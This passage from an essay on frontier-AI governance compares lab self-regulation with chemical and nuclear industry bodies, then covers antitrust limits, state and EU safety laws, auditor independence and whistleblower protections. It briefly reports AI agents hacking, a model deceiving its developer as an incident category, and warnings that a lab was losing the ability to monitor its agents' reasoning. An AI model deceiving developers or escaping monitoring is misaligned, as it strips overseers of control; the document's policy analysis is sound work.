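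Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied the years from 1988 to 2001, using methods meant to account for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, the codes worked best where members already had their own reason to follow them.

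From 2005 the association required members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. The effect is hard to isolate because the rule applied to all members and came with other reforms, including more public reporting. These auditors also check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, rather than how much it pollutes.

Evidence from other programmes suggests that outside checks and penalties help. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits, and found that certified American plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies in its industry, while a forestry programme that did expel members attracted the cleaner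 ones. The threat of expulsion may therefore work partly by discouraging careless companies from joining, which protects the programme's reputation but leaves those companies outside it.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The best-known success of industry self-regulation is the **Institute of Nuclear Power Operations** (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

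The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. They watch people work for about two weeks, then grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The plant's chief executive hears the grade in person and learns how it compares with other plants' grades in front of people he knows. A poor grade is embarrassing, and it also costs money, because the operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

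INPO keeps its reports from the public. That encourages staff to be frank with inspectors, but outsiders cannot tell whether a particular plant is bad. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, can see the reports, and the commission can close a plant.

Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, relied on the regulator's power to shut plants down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter about the company's management. The letter helped push out its top executives soon afterwards.

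American reactors became much more reliable over the following decade and had fewer emergency shutdowns. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Researchers cannot repeat King and Lenox's comparison either, because there are no non-members to compare with INPO's members.

Rees's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Anthropic's prospectus shows that AI companies share some of that fear. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so one company could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. Frontier labs sell to the same customers and are only months apart in capability.

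### Would Ostrom expect it to work?

Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied how people who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system keep from ruining it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Anyone could check compliance by counting cows, and the official who caught offenders kept half the fine.

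Ostrom drew eight principles from the arrangements that had lasted longest. The two that matter most here are that members, or people who answer to them, must monitor conduct, and that penalties must start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. In most of the lasting cases, people also expected to deal with one another for many years. Small groups have an advantage too, though some of the irrigation systems she studied had thousands of members.

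| Condition | Frontier labs in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few members | Mostly met in the United States, but Chinese labs and many open-model developers are outside |
| Visible conduct | Weak, because training happens inside private data centres |
| Graduated sanctions | Missing |
| Repeated dealings | Met for now, since labs release several models a year |

Embedded evaluators could make labs' conduct more visible if every lab admitted them on similar terms and let them compare findings. The prospect of dealing with each other repeatedly is a weaker reason for restraint than it seems, because a lab that expects AI to start improving itself may treat the next round as the last.

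Fines were very low in the irrigation systems of eastern Spain, which Ostrom also studied, but they let each farmer see that others were not getting away with cheating. Ostrom thought this reassurance mattered as much as deterrence, which fits the experiments in which people gave more once they could punish free riders. AI companies have no penalty for cheating that is harsher than a critical blog post but milder than a lawsuit.

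Törbel's villagers would also suffer if the pasture failed. But much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the labs, so a group of labs could administer its rules well and still make them too weak.

### From a forum to a standards authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the **Frontier Model Forum** in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks and helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. xAI has not joined. The forum resembles Responsible Care in its early years more than INPO, because it neither inspects nor punishes its members.

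Labs cooperate readily when it protects their products. By April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). All three gain from that, but a lab that delays a model gives the others an advantage.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger form of self-regulation, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

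OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A fuller summary of that report, which relies on unnamed sources, appears in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

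| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The three companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Backs the body, and could later make its tests compulsory | None at first |
| Leadership | A board with a majority of independent experts | Candidates under discussion |
| Testing | The body reviews models up to 30 days before release | Sets standards for outside tests; undecided whether to run its own |
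| Models covered | Every frontier model, from any country, open or closed | Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
| Penalty | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |

The plan would also set common rules for how companies report incidents, specify how they should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. These would be improvements. For example, two labs that interpreted the same promise differently could no longer both claim to have kept it.

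The plan lost its penalty between July and September. FINRA can fine stockbrokers or bar them from the industry. US law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the arrangement. As far as anyone has said, a lab that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

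Members of the working group also disagree about testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members think it has too few resources and that the authority should add its own tests. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work.

The choice of leaders will matter as much. Candidates under discussion include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and White House technology advisers from both the Trump and Biden administrations. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject well, but METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

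Some people in the industry fear that the authority will keep out competitors, especially developers of open models, because it would decide which models count as frontier models and which tests they must pass. ARI's *the path for federal frontier ai governance*, from a group that campaigns for federal rules, objects to developers writing the rules that bind them, since they might gain from weak ones. Three large labs could write rules that are too expensive for small rivals to follow if they were more worried about newcomers, or too weak to protect the public if they were more worried about their own release dates.

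The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so in December that deadline had not yet passed. Other efforts have partly overtaken their plan. The White House accord's signatories already have a December deadline for hiring outside auditors, and Congress is considering three serious bills that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If one passed, the authority could have a regulator in the background, as INPO did.

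### When rivals may not agree

Competition law limits what any such body can do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, which was lawful as long as each decided independently.

Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a promise by rival labs to slow down together could count as a restriction of output. If a court decided that the promise had no purpose other than restricting output, the law firm thinks a safety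 justification would probably not save it.

A 1978 Supreme Court ruling is an awkward precedent for industries that police themselves. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price for a job, arguing that cut-price engineering could be dangerous. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

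David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both his view and that of John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the labs put themselves in a difficult position by announcing that they wanted to slow down. In his view, they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect.

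The table gives a rough idea of the risk. Much depends on the details of each arrangement.

| What rival labs might do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each delay its own model, without consulting the others | Very low |
| Warn each other about a new attack or a flaw in their models | Low |
| Write common safety tests, while each sets its own release dates | Moderate |
| Agree on release dates or a limit on training | High |
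| Agree not to be safer than the law requires | High |

The situation in the last row has happened in another industry. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. In this case, competition law protected the public from an industry deciding for itself what standard was reasonable.

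Officials in 2026 saw little need to exempt AI labs from antitrust law. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning the labs wanted protection from competitors. Biden-era officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also opposed an exemption. Kanter said genuine safety work did not need one, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

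Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He was considering updating 2014 guidance that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, and he offered to meet any lab with a concern. As of 17 September, none had asked his office for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies did approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

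In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the anonymous views of a group of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. One mentioned the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies may need the guidance, because the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

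Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, however. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Chief executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily made an agreement, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times the damage they suffered, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep it out of discussions with rivals about timing.

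The law leaves AI labs free to inspect one another and share lessons, as members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did. An agreement to limit the speed of development would do the most to remove the reward for rushing, but it also carries the most legal risk. INPO's members never needed such an agreement because they gained nothing by starting a reactor a month before another operator.

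A statute could impose such a limit without competitors having to agree to it, and US law allows rivals to lobby together for one. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

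## Enforcement by law, auditors and employees

American state laws on frontier AI require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a state can sue a company for breaking rules the company wrote. None of these laws limits how fast a lab may develop frontier AI.

### One promise under four laws

Suppose a company says in its framework that it will not release a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons until it has switched on classifiers that block dangerous requests. A rival releases a similar model. The classifiers need another month of work, and the company releases its model without them.

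Before 2026 the company would mainly have risked its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The company broke its own framework by releasing the model, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the company also tells the public that the classifiers are working, it may commit a second violation, because the law forbids materially false statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

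The company could avoid the first violation by rewriting its framework before the release. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but would not need anyone's consent. SB 53 therefore holds a company only to its current framework, which may be weaker than the one that attracted its staff and customers.

New York's RAISE Act will impose the same duty from January 2027, with higher penalties for repeat violations. It also lets a new state office write further reporting rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual outside audit from 2028, which should reveal the missing classifiers even if no employee complains.

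The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own frameworks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and to proceed only if a model stays within that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. In the example, the European Commission could demand documents, test the model, fine the company and order it to withdraw the model from the European market.

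| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| Annual revenue that triggers the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
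| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois duty to have a framework starts. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it starts in 2028, along with the audits, while *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) says that only the audits start that late.

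The American penalties are tiny for the companies they cover. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, the European maximum would be about $2 billion a year, enough for a board to discuss but much less than a long pause might cost. A company that weighed only the fine against the lost sales would therefore release the model. But a state lawsuit could also hurt the company, because it would let government lawyers demand internal documents and might frighten customers.

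SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

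By early December 2026, no frontier lab was known to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company treated as "High" risk for hacking, without safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. This defence suggests that companies may benefit from ambiguity in the rules they write for themselves.

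As with the 2026 accord, the threat of enforcement gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence, but its lawyers would have had good reason to welcome the change. The European code reduces this problem by specifying some of what a framework must contain.

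### When a broken promise is deception

The consumer protection law that could give the 2026 accord some force also covers a company's own framework, even where no AI statute applies. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead customers, that their interpretation was reasonable, and that it mattered to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent.

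In the example, the FTC would have a good case if the company had advertised its classifiers to hospitals and the hospitals had bought the model partly for that reason. Its case would be weaker if the promise appeared only on page 30 of a framework that no customer had read, and weaker still if the company had openly withdrawn the promise before the sale.

Even a successful case may not bring an immediate fine, because the FTC usually can't seek penalties until a company violates an existing order. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The penalty was large, but it came eight years after the settlement, which is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

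On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation, opened that summer, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into possible unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

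Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas. It requested documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and information about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC intends to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. An unnamed source told Axios that the FTC also planned to seek testimony from top executives. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the investigation.

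States can also bring deception cases. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to harm. They want penalties and court orders against misleading claims. OpenAI said it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

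The states also say that OpenAI misled users about how well it had tested ChatGPT, and they cite hacking by its agents, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. But the cases are mostly about harm to chatbot users. The same law would be harder to apply to a lab that had taken a small risk of catastrophe without telling customers anything false.

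### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An attorney general who suspects that an AI developer has broken a promise needs evidence, and in Illinois an auditor is supposed to supply some of it. The developer will choose and pay that auditor. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects audits comes from factories in India.

The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system by randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years. Under the new system, plants could not choose their auditors. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, engineers rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

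Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement was not due only to better auditors. Once the reports became more accurate, the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

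Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. The Illinois rules include few of these changes.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| How pay works | The plant negotiates the fee | Fixed fee, with rewards for accuracy in the second year | The fee may not depend on the findings |
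| Who receives the report | The regulator | The regulator | State officials and the public, after the developer's redactions |

Illinois does bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This rule might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two have a joint business group. The developer must also give the auditor the materials the auditor reasonably needs, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But even an auditor paid a fixed fee knows that the developer can hire a different one next year.

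The developer also decides what to remove from the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Officials might obtain it in a lawsuit, but they would first need reason to suspect the developer had hidden something important.

Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its framework and has adequate internal controls, but they do not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. A developer could therefore pass every audit even if its framework set thresholds so high that no model ever reached them.

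Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for factory chimneys. Few organisations can examine a frontier model competently, and some of them already work for the labs. An engineer also can't recheck a judgment about a model's dangers with a second instrument, as they could a chimney's emissions. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to be honest that a local emissions auditor may lack. Still, a public body could choose the evaluator from a short list, collect the fees from all the labs and read the full reports.

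A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but an auditor that was too lenient could lose its licence and therefore all its clients.

### What employees can do

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does. But they may not report it, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, many own shares, and the company can dismiss them.

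In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, which he estimated put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

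OpenAI's threat could work even if the company never carried it out, because people who fear losing most of their savings tend to keep quiet. The threat also makes the earlier silence of former staff harder to interpret, since some of them may have had no complaints.

Several safety employees have since resigned and publicly explained why. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, left in September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). An employee who resigns like this gives up a good deal, which makes the warning more believable. But the company also loses a worried employee, who can no longer report what happens there.

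A few days later, on 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They warned that the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

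Korbak said OpenAI had told him only verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, as reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

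OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company gave no details and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

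Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements. The researchers may have broken a real rule, and their managers may also have been more willing to enforce it against people who caused trouble. Either way, employees who work with outside evaluators now have reason to be more careful about what they share, which could make the evaluations less useful.

California's SB 53 would protect only some of the disclosures the three describe. It covers employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include METR or newspapers.

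Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify if he reasonably believed that the danger was that serious. If he could show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway. This is a heavier burden than defendants usually face in civil cases. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and to share those reports with directors every quarter.

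Illinois copied California's protections, but New York's act has none, according to DLA Piper. California's legislators removed contractors from the protected group before passing the bill, although a contractor who tests models may see the same problems as an employee.

### Do safety rules protect the largest labs?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because rules can keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andrew Ferguson made the same charge about the labs' request for an antitrust exemption in his remark about moat-digging.

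The economic argument is sound, though limited. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with $68 billion in annual revenue spends about 0.03% of it on compliance, while a company with $600 million spends more than 3%. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, seems to have had this kind of effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% just after the law took effect, and that the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

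Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the three American states largely did. The states' heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In California, smaller companies that train frontier models must publish basic information and report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. The exemption helps less when a challenger has just passed the threshold, as the 3% figure shows, and such a company is more likely than a start-up to threaten the leaders.

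Anyone who alleges regulatory capture also has to explain why large companies fought these laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Some companies may want rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, but lawmakers can't judge from that motive whether a particular rule would reduce the danger. A requirement to test whether models can help people make biological weapons could do so even if its supporters stood to gain, though a licence that only three companies could afford would deserve more suspicion.

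### What companies asked for

Companies have often been keener on regulation in general than on particular bills.

| Company | What it said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023 | Lobbied to soften the EU AI Act, opposed SB 1047 and raised concerns about SB 53 |
| Anthropic | Called for binding rules on frontier developers | Sought weaker enforcement before harm occurs in SB 1047, then gave it qualified support; backed SB 53 |
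| Meta | Said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" | Refused to sign the European code and funded political groups opposed to state AI laws |

Meta's statements and conduct on regulation are the most consistent, though both favor less of it, and OpenAI's are the least consistent. In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high risk, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. A supporter of regulation can reasonably oppose a badly written bill, and OpenAI has said it prefers national rules to state ones. But supporting only rules that do not yet exist does not require a company to give anything up.

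Anthropic supported SB 53, which put it at odds with most of its industry. Supporting the bill was a fairly small sacrifice, because Anthropic already had a published framework and the bill had become much weaker by the time it passed. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Legislature.

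New York's act changed in a similar way. Its maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

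AI companies backed the Illinois audit bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Before it passed, amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also moved a start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A state can therefore make audits compulsory with the industry's consent, at least when the labs choose the auditors.

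People in the industry also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting in a personal capacity. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a rival group that supports AI safety rules.

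### Where national law runs out

Legislation moves more slowly than AI development. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, introduced the first bill in February 2024. The first compulsory audit in any state will start almost four years later, and labs release several models a year. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, and he predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state published recommendations for further laws in November, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

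The federal government could undo some of this. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

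Regulators also depend on the companies for most of what they know. Under SB 53, labs choose their own thresholds, assess their own models and summarize for the state the risks of using them internally. Officials who receive only a summary may not know what to ask about. The FTC's subpoenas, by contrast, can compel a company to hand over documents, but the agency confirmed them only after the summer's breaches had become public.

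National borders also limit enforcement, though less than companies sometimes suggest. A state can apply its rules to any company that does business there, including a foreign one, so American labs need not be at a disadvantage against foreign rivals for the same local customers. It has much less power over a Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and has no office or customers in the state.

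A lab can also keep a model out of a market with strict rules. The European Commission can order a lab to stop selling a dangerous model in Europe, but the lab could still use it elsewhere to write code, run experiments and train its successor.
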